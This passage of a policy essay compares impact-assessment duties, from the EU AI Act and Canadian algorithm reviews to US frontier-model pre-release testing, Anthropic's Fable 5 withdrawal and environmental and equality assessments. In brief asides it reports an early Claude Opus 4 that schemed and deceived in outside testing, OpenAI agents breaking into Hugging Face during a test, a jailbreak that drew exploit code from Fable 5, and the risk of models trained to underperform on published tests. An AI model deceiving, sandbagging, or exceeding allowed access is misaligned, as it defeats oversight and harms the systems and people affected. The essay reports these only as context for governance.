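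The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk systems. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe who it will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator of the results but do not need its approval.

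No one has yet had to do one of these assessments. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring. The Parliament adopted the change on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the Council's representative signed it on 8 July (Matheson's *The AI Digital Omnibus* (2026)). Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) attributes the delay largely to late technical standards and guidance. Public authorities using these systems still have to meet their data protection duties in the meantime.

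### Who can act on the assessment

The academic argument for assessing algorithms began by borrowing explicitly from environmental law. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed that public agencies assess their automated systems, publish the results, let outside researchers examine them and take public comments. Under its proposal, people could then challenge an inadequate assessment. Canada adopted the self-assessment and publication, along with expert review for some systems. Its directive does not require a comment period. It gives people recourse against a decision in their own case, such as a refused visa, but no way to contest the assessment of the system used.

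In 2021 Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, examined what would happen if private companies had to carry out impact assessments. He described two aims, which were to make developers think about harm early and to leave records from which governments can learn how to regulate. He expected companies' own interests to weaken the early thinking, because the duty relies on their good faith. The records could still be worth having, which is a reasonable defence of a weak duty. But that defence requires the records to exist and be public, and under New York's law most employers have left none.

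In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) put less weight on the impact assessment itself than on who can use it to make demands. They start from a standard account of accountability, in which an actor, such as a developer, must explain itself to a forum, such as a regulator, which can impose consequences. They argue that this is not enough, because a regulator that depends on a company's own reports gradually comes to judge the company on the company's terms, and that the public must also be able to hold the regulator to account, as people do through the courts in environmental law.

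American courts are much less helpful to people harmed by software. Metcalf and his colleagues give the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. Biased training data in facial recognition can put a whole group at greater risk, but Williams could sue only because he was injured individually. The group had no legal way to demand that the police stop using the biased data. Companies also have a reason not to look for harm, since a court can hold them liable for dangers they knew about. A duty to assess could counter this by making them look, but the developer would still write most of the assessment and choose what to include.

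Their argument fits the cases above better than an argument about questionnaires does, because better questions did not seem to be the main thing missing in either New York or Canada. New York's job applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know about, and the city does not ask about such tools. Canada's form is more elaborate, but the secretariat that oversees it has had to propose ways of finding out whether departments complied.

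The questions have some influence on the people who answer them. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), 38 students in an American university course spent 80 minutes on an exercise in which teams of three or four, with roles such as product manager, filled in a form from the Canadian government, a US government council or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose video chatbot, and the others assessed one that interviews job candidates.

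Before and after the exercise, the students chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness or safety, for the product they were assessing. Half changed their choice. Their average concern about this kind of AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and their average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. The researchers ran no significance tests. Every student filled in a form, so the changes could have come from the discussion alone. People may also change their answers for no particular reason when asked the same question twice within an hour or so.

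The differences between the forms are better evidence, because discussion alone would explain them less easily. Five students who used Microsoft's form named stereotyping as a new concern, and nobody using the other forms did. Several who used the US form, the only form with questions about children, became concerned about them. Some students also raised harms that nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses, and more students proposed remedies as well as problems.

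This suggests that assessors tend to find the harms they are asked about. If so, a form with questions mainly about data will lead them to raise concerns about data, and whoever writes the questions partly decides what the assessment will find. But the students had no product to protect and no manager who wanted a low score, so an official who needs 32 points instead of 33 may read the same questions differently.

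## Rules for assessing frontier AI models before release, and release decisions since 2025

Canadian officials answer a questionnaire that the Treasury Board wrote, whereas the developer of a frontier model usually writes both the questions and the answers, and in most cases also decides whether to release the model. Governments have started to add their own requirements, and by December 2026 four sets of rules covered the strongest models.

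### Who has to assess what

| Rules | Trigger | Who writes the assessment | Who reviews it | What the public sees | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own safety frameworks | The model nears a danger threshold that the company has set | The developer | Company staff, sometimes invited outside testers | Usually a "system card" or "model card" | The company's leaders |
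| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Training used more than 10^25 calculations, or the Commission designates the model | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The Commission's AI Office | At most a summary | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 (New York and Illinois have similar laws) | Training used more than 10^26 calculations, with fuller duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer | No one before release, but the attorney general can sue | The framework and a report on each new model | None, only fines |
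| US executive order of June 2026 | The National Security Agency finds advanced hacking ability | Government testers, if the developer volunteers the model | The same agencies | Nothing | None under the order, but the Commerce Department can use export controls |

A safety framework is a company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each lists capabilities that worry the company, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets thresholds for them. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them even during development. The company can change the thresholds, and OpenAI's 2025 revision lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk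 system without comparable safeguards.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the AI Office a report on each new model around the time of release, explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by then into line. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The delay the EU agreed in 2026 applies to high-risk systems such as hiring tools, not to these models.

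California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less, much as the fear of lawsuits may encourage vague environmental forecasts. Companies must also publish a report on each new model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, but they may do so on the day of release. Outsiders can then check whether the report exists, but they cannot use it to influence the decision to release the model.

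*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the purpose of the Californian law as producing evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and government bodies check what they say. The report's contributors know the subject well, but some have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which the law covers, or the state emergency office that receives incident reports under it. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

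The EU, California and the American order use different triggers, so they cover different models. The EU's rules would cover a start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a model using 5 × 10^25 calculations, but California's would not. Both would cover a company with $2 billion in revenue that uses 3 × 10^26 calculations. A model trained with only 8 × 10^24 calculations and then fine-tuned until it is very good at breaking into computers would fall below both thresholds, though the Commission could still designate it. The American order would apply to that model, because the order's trigger is hacking ability, but only if the company came forward.

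De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes a computing threshold as a screen, not a definition of risk. The threshold is convenient because developers can know how much computation they will use before training starts. But they can also structure a training run to stay below the threshold, and better algorithms achieve more with the same amount of computation.

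### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. The Trump administration, which had favoured light regulation, began to change its approach. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in early May the Commerce Department, whose testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month President Trump withdrew a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model.

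He signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. A clause in the same section rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or permit.

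The 30 days come before a model's release to the partners, though many reports described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the model can then stay with the partners, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that in principle it could stay there indefinitely. Two general clauses near the end of the order also turned out to matter. One preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the other denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court.

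On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Under American export controls, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

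According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same, and that recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

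InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the safety issue and that the model would return to general release as soon as possible. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding than before. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. In the same post, it promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to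 work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. By the time the administration's compulsory measure ended, the company had promised more voluntary cooperation.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only as a limited preview, at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the request to two White House offices, one that handles cybersecurity and one that advises on science and technology. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 government-approved companies took part in the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI did more testing, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington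 to answer questions, and the company launched the models publicly on 9 July.

The White House denied that it had approved the launch, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI had been showing the government the models for about a month before the preview, so the whole process took around six weeks. That did not break the 30-day limit, because the framework did not yet exist and the limit covers only part of the process.

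Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August they went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials would not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

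The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list that came with the refusal. The list includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July and a seven-page draft order that the government cites as its record of the scheme's legal authority. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The dates suggest that officials kept clearing partners for at least two months after GPT-5.6 reached the public.

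The public also learns less from the testers than it used to. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo described publishing them as one of the unit's main jobs, alongside testing. By November the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

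### Whether this is a licensing system

A model that finds flaws in the software of banks and hospitals helps whoever gets it first, so the government has good reason to give defenders a head start. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. De Mooy, who is critical of the framework, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle. There is also a reason for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a company could train a model to do badly on a published test and so escape designation.

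The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary only in name, because no company can now treat a White House request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think-tank is left-leaning and often opposes the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

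The disagreement is partly about what counts as a licence. The order creates no licensing requirement, as the White House says. But the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). So for 18 days one company needed a licence under export-control law. The clause disclaiming licensing covers only its own section of the order, and another clause preserves the Commerce Department's powers.

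It is unclear whether OpenAI could have refused to restrict access to GPT-5.6. It had begun showing the model to officials before the action against Anthropic, so fear was not its only reason for cooperating. But the request to restrict access came after that action, when refusing looked much riskier. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly argues that under the rules a developer seems free to ignore the government's concerns but knows it could suffer for doing so. Outsiders cannot tell how much the threat influenced OpenAI, and a company that expects to need the government's goodwill again has little reason to say.

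Other critics worry more about who controls the system than about whether it is a licence. Just Security's essay calls the danger a political chokepoint, a point everyone must pass through that lets whoever controls it reward allies and punish enemies. Large developers might welcome that, since "trusted partner" status would give them an advantage over smaller rivals. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a government that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. The fear rests on the absence of published criteria and on the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that an appeals court had upheld one of the Pentagon's designations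 of the company as a supply-chain risk, while another court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

Secrecy strengthens both complaints. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. De Mooy suggests a compromise modelled on export control, where for decades the government published the strength of encryption that needed a licence but kept its assessment methods classified. Publishing what triggers a review would let companies know in advance whether it applied to them, and publishing a list of outcomes would let others see whether similar models were treated similarly.

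Others think the scheme is too weak. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a voluntary review cannot reach a reckless developer, the kind that most needs it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also excludes open models, so it does nothing about strong Chinese models that anyone can download. And it covers only hacking, and only ahead of a release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, before any release decision had been made. California's law at least requires large developers to give the state summaries of the risks from using models internally.

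### A ledger of eight release decisions

The rules show who may change a release, but not how often assessments have led to changes. The ledger below can't show that either, because its eight decisions are well-known cases and not a random sample, but it can show how assessments change releases. It draws mainly on what developers published or announced.

| Release | Who decided | What changed | What would probably have happened otherwise |
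|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google | Nothing visible | The same release |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | Safeguards | Release with the lighter protections of earlier models |
| OpenAI's open-weight models, August 2025 | OpenAI | Timing | Release a few weeks earlier |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Access | A wider release, perhaps limited by computing capacity |
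| GPT-5.5-Cyber, spring 2026 | OpenAI | Access, with no particular assessment cited | Unclear |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launch, June 2026 | Anthropic | Safeguards and access | Mythos-level ability stays with a few partners, or goes on sale with weaker filters |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawal and return | Commerce Department | Access, timing and safeguards | Both models stay available |
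| GPT-5.6, June to July 2026 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Access and timing | Open release on 26 June |

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on its significant new models. Google said it had tested the model before release, and the late report does not prove otherwise. But people outside the company could not use a report published after the release to influence it, and nothing in the public record suggests that the testing changed the launch. If Google used its test results internally, the testing was more than box-ticking, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

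**Claude Opus 4.** Anthropic could not rule out from its tests that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon. It had not established that the model was over its threshold for stricter protections, but it applied them anyway. These protections, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, include better defences against theft of the model and classifiers that block dangerous answers about such weapons. Uncertainty led to more safeguards in this case, whereas it lowers the risk score in Canada's questionnaire.

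The review fairly clearly changed the release, because Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without these protections. Anthropic was already developing the classifiers, though, so it might have introduced some of them later for other reasons. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo Research, an outside testing group, also advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived too often, and Anthropic trained the model further before the launch. The advice was easy to act on because the model was still unfinished. Anthropic would probably have found at least part of the problem in its own tests.

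**OpenAI's open-weight models.** Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it after release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of the company's open-weight model in June 2025 because of an unexpected research result, and again in July for more safety tests. OpenAI then trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what a malicious user might do, and found that it still fell short of the "High" threshold. OpenAI released two models on 5 August.

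The tests probably delayed the release by a few weeks, but they did not restrict who could have the models. OpenAI waited for the results before going ahead, so the tests were more than a formality. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open model, on the day Altman announced the delay. OpenAI did not give this as a reason.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their software, and did not put it on general sale. The company's earlier flagship models had gone on sale at launch, so the most likely reason for the difference is this model's hacking ability, though limited computing capacity is another possibility. When Anthropic planned to add 70 more organisations, the White House objected, partly over security and partly because it doubted that Anthropic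 had enough computing power to serve them and the government. This objection came before the executive order and is the earliest sign in the ledger of officials influencing who could use a model.

Hart, a reporter for The Verge, wrote that OpenAI would first offer GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised hacking model, to selected "cyber defenders". Altman announced the restriction without citing a particular test result. It may have followed from an assessment, from Anthropic's example or from the nature of the product, since a tool built for security professionals has few other customers.

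**The launch of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.** In June, Anthropic sold Fable 5 with heavy safeguards and kept Mythos 5 for a few partners. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help it detect misuse, although it knew some customers would object. These sacrifices make the safeguards more credible than a statement of good intentions would. The classifiers used as safeguards also made the product worse for some users. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so in up to 5% the system sent at least one request to an older model.

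Anthropic had kept the earlier Mythos model from the public, so the safeguards here probably made a wider release possible. They did not restrict a release that would have happened anyway, so a researcher who counted only restrictions would miss their effect.

**The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.** Formal assessment played little part in this, the largest decision change in the ledger. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department acted on a single report of a narrower technique. Anthropic later found that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit.

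That comparison comes from the company that wanted the ban lifted, and the government has not published its own analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something more serious. Without the directive, the models would almost certainly have stayed available. Anthropic might have blocked the technique anyway, though probably less urgently and perhaps with a narrower classifier. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the two weeks of joint work with ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a phrase that could cover more than one software flaw.

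The directive worked only because users reached the models through Anthropic's servers and its cloud partners. If Anthropic had released the weights, as OpenAI did with its open models, nobody could have switched Anthropic's models off.

**GPT-5.6.** In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it limited the preview because the government asked it to, and because a phased release is prudent since tests cannot capture every way people may use a model. The company had assessed the model as below the "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the code of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and pieces of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

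Altman's post on the launch day largely settles whether the officials' request caused the restriction. As the Center for American Progress quotes it, he called the limited preview "bad news" and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. This admission that OpenAI had not chosen the restriction is stronger evidence than a company's praise of its own caution. The request therefore delayed general access by 13 days and limited the preview to about 20 companies. It is not known whether the extra testing led to any change in the model or its safeguards before 9 July. OpenAI had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a powerful AI chip to search for universal jailbreaks, which it describes as part of its normal preparation, not as a response to officials.

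Forlini reported in August that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. No account of that review mentions a change to access, safeguards or timing. The review may have been a useful check that found nothing wrong. Because the framework is secret and CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, a review like this leaves researchers almost nothing to compare.

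## What separated the duties that changed decisions from those that did not

Government reviews of frontier models are too recent to show which of their features matter. Mandatory impact assessments have longer records and differ in who writes them, who checks them and who can stop a decision.

| Feature | Environmental impact statements (US) | Regulatory impact analysis (US, EU) | Rural proofing (England, Northern Ireland) | Gender mainstreaming (EU, Canada, Britain) | Automated-system assessments (Canada, New York City, EU) |
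|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Federal action with significant effects | US: rules with effects above $100m a year. EU: major proposals | Almost any policy or service | Almost any policy | Canada: software used in official decisions. New York: hiring tools. EU: high-risk use of personal data |
| Timing | Before approval | Before the proposal | Before the decision, but often late | Before the decision, but often late | Before launch. New York: every year |
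| Author | The agency | The agency or Commission department | The body making the policy | The body making the policy | The user of the system. New York: an auditor the employer hires |
| Independent reviewer | Judges, if someone sues | OIRA in the US, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board in the EU | None | EU: the same Board. Canada: central agencies, weakly | Canada: outside experts for riskier systems. EU: the data regulator, if the user reports high risk |
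| Power to stop | Courts | OIRA, the Board and, for US rules, courts | Northern Ireland: courts | Britain: courts | EU: the data regulator. Canada: senior officials, for the riskiest systems |
| Publication | Yes | Yes | Northern Ireland: yearly list. England: optional | Patchy | Canada: yes, with gaps. New York: a summary |
| Outside challenge | Lawsuits | US: lawsuits over the rule. EU: mostly complaints to the Ombudsman | Northern Ireland: lawsuits | Britain: lawsuits | Mostly complaints about one's own case |
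| Follow-up | Rare | Rare | Planned on the form, then unchecked | Canada: three national audits | New York: the yearly audit |
| Evidence of decision change | Moderate | Strong for a few rules, weak in general | Weak | Weak, apart from some court cases | Very weak |

The duties backed by a strong power to stop a proposal also have better evidence that they changed decisions. This is partly because a lawsuit or formal review leaves drafts, dates and reasons that a researcher can read years later, so the evidence would be better even if decisions changed no more often. Countries also differ in many ways besides their rules, so it is more informative to compare decisions under the same duty where one feature differed.

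### Rural proofing before and after the statute

Northern Ireland relied on a policy commitment until 2017 and on a statute afterwards. Shortall and Sherry report in *Rural proofing in Northern Ireland* that the agriculture department's own 2015 review found the use of the old policy "disappointing", particularly its influence on policymaking. England, which still relied on a policy commitment, was doing no better. A Defra review that year found that more than half of the impact assessments it examined ignored rural issues even though the policy would affect rural areas, and only 11% had robust evidence. After the Northern Irish statute, most of the properly completed forms in DAERA's small sample recorded some influence. This doesn't establish that the statute increased influence, because the 2015 review assessed the whole policy, while the later sample recorded officials' own answers on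 a handful of forms. The only certain change is that officials completed more paperwork.

A recent court case is a better test, because a council challenged a single decision on four grounds, only one of which depended on the Act. In December 2022 the Department for Communities set its annual grant to Northern Ireland's poorer councils at £8.924 million, about £13 million less than they had ended up receiving the year before. Mid Ulster District Council had budgeted for £3.043 million and got £1.825 million. It argued that the cut was irrational, that the department should have consulted it, that officials had breached equality law, and that they had ignored rural needs.

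In *Application by Mid-Ulster District Council for Judicial Review*, the judge, Scoffield (2025), accepted only the council's argument about rural needs. The department admitted that it had no document analysing those needs. It pointed out that the grant formula favours thinly populated districts, but the council was objecting to the total, and the formula only divides it. Gordon Lyons, the communities minister, has since reported 247 rural assessments by the same department, so a high count does not mean that officials assess the decisions that matter most.

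The council won its case only because of the Act, and it got no more money. In *Ruling on Relief and Costs* (Scoffield, 2025), the judge declared the decision unlawful but refused to quash it, because the financial year had ended two years earlier. He expected the department to consider the rural effects in later grants, so the ruling could still change a decision. The earlier judgment had found that the department cut the grant because it was discretionary and therefore easy to reduce. A rural assessment would have shown the department's head which districts would suffer, but the department would still have been tens of millions of pounds short.

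### American analyses with and without a court behind them

The Consumer Product Safety Commission stopped analysing costs and benefits once Congress relaxed the requirement, so the requirement had evidently been producing the documents.

Carrigan and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because every rule in their sample had gone through White House review. Better analysis helped in court only where the agency had explained how it used the analysis, so judges put pressure mainly on the analyses that agencies chose to cite. White House review alone seems to have improved quality less, since the average score of environmental analyses barely changed after 1990.

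Legal Planet's *NEPA as a veto point* (2025) argues that lawsuits stop agencies from publishing general environmental statements with little or no information. The 1971 ruling against the Atomic Energy Commission fits that argument. But the threat of lawsuits also led agencies to write statements hundreds of pages long, with more padding as well as more effort.

The strength of the threat depends on the judges. The Environmental Law Institute found that environmental groups won 58% of their appeals before panels with a majority of judges appointed by Democratic presidents, and 10% before panels with a Republican-appointed majority. Because appeals courts mostly assign judges by lot, researchers could avoid many of the usual problems by comparing what happened to similar projects whose cases went to panels with different majorities. This would measure the effect of losing a case but not the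 effect of fearing one, because an agency does not know who its judges will be when it writes the statement.

### European drafts that failed review

In *Meet the critics*, Senninger and Blom Hansen analysed the text of 673 Regulatory Scrutiny Board opinions and compared almost 100 proposals in draft and final form. They conclude that the Commission's departments take the Board seriously.

Even if drafts with negative opinions changed more than others, the opinions may not have caused the changes. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejects the weakest drafts, and officials might have revised those most anyway. It would be fairer to compare drafts that narrowly failed with drafts that narrowly passed. There should be plenty of both, because the line between passing and failing is not sharp. For example, when the Board passed the assessment on investment funds at the second attempt, it noted improvements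 but still found "significant shortcomings".

Another file shows how easily a researcher could give the Board too much credit. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment report accompanying the proposal for an Industrial Accelerator Act* includes a negative opinion on an "Industrial Decarbonisation Accelerator Act". When officials resubmitted the assessment in October 2025, "Decarbonisation" had gone from the title, and the Board let them proceed. The Board reviews analysis and does not choose the names of laws, so the change was probably political, but a comparison of the two versions would count it as an effect of the Board's review.

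Some of the Board's critics think it has too much influence. A 2023 study by the campaign group LobbyControl and the Chamber of Labour in Vienna examined the Board's effect on several laws, including those on minimum wages and the right to repair. The study supported a complaint that the Board lacks expertise in social and environmental policy. The European Commission rejected the study's findings and replied that the complaint was based on a misunderstanding of the Board's role, which is to control the quality of the analysis.

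### Equality decisions that reached a court

British public authorities lost or conceded four of the equality cases discussed so far, as well as Mid Ulster's rural case. Only the Ealing claimants kept what they were fighting for. The minister who had to reconsider closing the Independent Living Fund closed it three months later than planned, and the court left the higher tuition fees in place. The fourth equality case, *Hunt*, concerned a cut to youth services in North Somerset in 2012–13. The Court of Appeal found that the council had acted unlawfully but called retaking a decision about an expired budget "close to absurd". Scoffield followed *Hunt* in the Mid Ulster case.

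A duty that relies on courts therefore works poorly for budgets, because a budget lasts a year and the Mid Ulster judgment came 27 months after the decision. Scoffield warned that judges would watch for authorities that tried to "play for time".

Authorities also win some of these challenges. In June 2025 the High Court dismissed a challenge to a plan to replace two air ambulance bases in mid and north Wales with one, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Judicial review over reorganisation of air ambulance services in Wales fails* (2025). Residents would lose a nearby base, but the Turner judgment notes that the new one would have longer hours. A court that weighed that loss against that gain would be making the decision itself.

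There is no comparable record of unchallenged decisions. Even if there were, they would not be a neutral comparison, because claimants choose cases where the analysis looks thin. If the duty works mostly through fear of a lawsuit, its largest effects are in decisions that never reached a judge.

### Timing, publication and reviewers without power

Even a duty that people can enforce in court does little if officials start late. In the Mid Ulster case, the size of the grant was more or less settled by 7 November 2022. Officials completed the equality form on 14 December, and the head of the department approved the grant a week later. The Western Trust's *Rural Needs Impact Assessment* (2023) is dated January 2023 but covers the suspension of emergency surgery at an Enniskillen hospital from 5 December 2022. The trust may have been updating an earlier version, or may have had no choice about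 the suspension, but residents could not have used the January version to object beforehand. American land-use plans changed mostly before the public saw a draft, when staff knew that a public draft was coming.

Publication by itself has had little visible effect. Muir presents returns from 37 Northern Irish authorities, but when an Assembly member asked what the assessments had improved, several ministers could not say. The infrastructure minister's reply (McGlone, 2026, *AQW 37757/22-27*) also showed that the Act does not list her department's arm's-length bodies, so the state-owned bus and water companies have no duty to consider rural needs.

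Reviewers with no power to stop anything did not do much better. England had independent rural monitors until 2013, and their reports repeated much the same message each time. Shortall and Sherry regard it as a weakness that one body in Northern Ireland both advised departments and checked on them. The English record suggests that separating the two jobs would not have been enough.

### Fire alarms and audit trails

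Two theories offer reasons for these results. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, a 1989 law review article, treat procedure as a way for politicians to control officials they cannot watch. Once an agency has departed from a political bargain, the politicians who made the bargain often cannot restore it. Suppose the House wants a pollution limit of 10, the Senate wants 20 and the president wants 30, and they compromise on 18. If the agency then sets the limit at 25, both chambers would like to return to 18, but the president prefers 25 and would veto the bill.

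Politicians respond by making the agency move slowly and in public. It must announce its plan, take comments and write down its reasons, which gives the people the law was meant to help time to complain to a politician or a court. The article calls these complaints "fire alarms". Politicians also choose who can complain and how much force their complaints have. For example, the burden of proof favours patients when a drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it, and manufacturers when a regulator must prove that a chemical is dangerous before restricting it.

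The accounting scholar Michael Power is more sceptical. In *The Audit Society*, he traces the growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. An auditor cannot watch every operation in a hospital, so he or she reads the hospital's records of its own checks. Managers learn to keep good records, which protect them while the surgeons work as before. Power also allows for the opposite danger, that staff reorganise their work to suit the auditor. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* examines why such practices keep spreading despite widespread criticism. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) says critics had asked for the mechanism, and he answers with a model of how the audit trail forms and shapes organisations.

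The fire-alarm theory fits large American construction projects, where opponents are organised, learn of the plan early and can sue. It also fits the Southall Black Sisters case in Ealing. It explains the weakness of New York's hiring law, since applicants who do not know that software screened them cannot raise an alarm. A legal challenge did raise the alarm in Mid Ulster, but the money had gone by the time the court responded.

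Power's theory fits most of the Northern Irish returns, Berlin's unsupported statements of "no gender impact", and the Canadian department that pasted one paragraph into six answers. These officials answered to someone who checked whether the form existed. Employers in New York produced very few documents, as Power's theory would also predict when nobody is checking.

Environmental statements fit both theories. The threat of a lawsuit moves some projects away from wetlands, and it also adds hundreds of pages that protect the agency in court. The American cutback of 2025 and 2026 will help separate the two effects. If the threat of a lawsuit was changing decisions, agencies that no longer publish drafts should start to approve more harmful routes and drop conditions they used to accept. If the statements were mostly legal protection, they will get shorter and the projects will look much the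 same.

### Governments that already care

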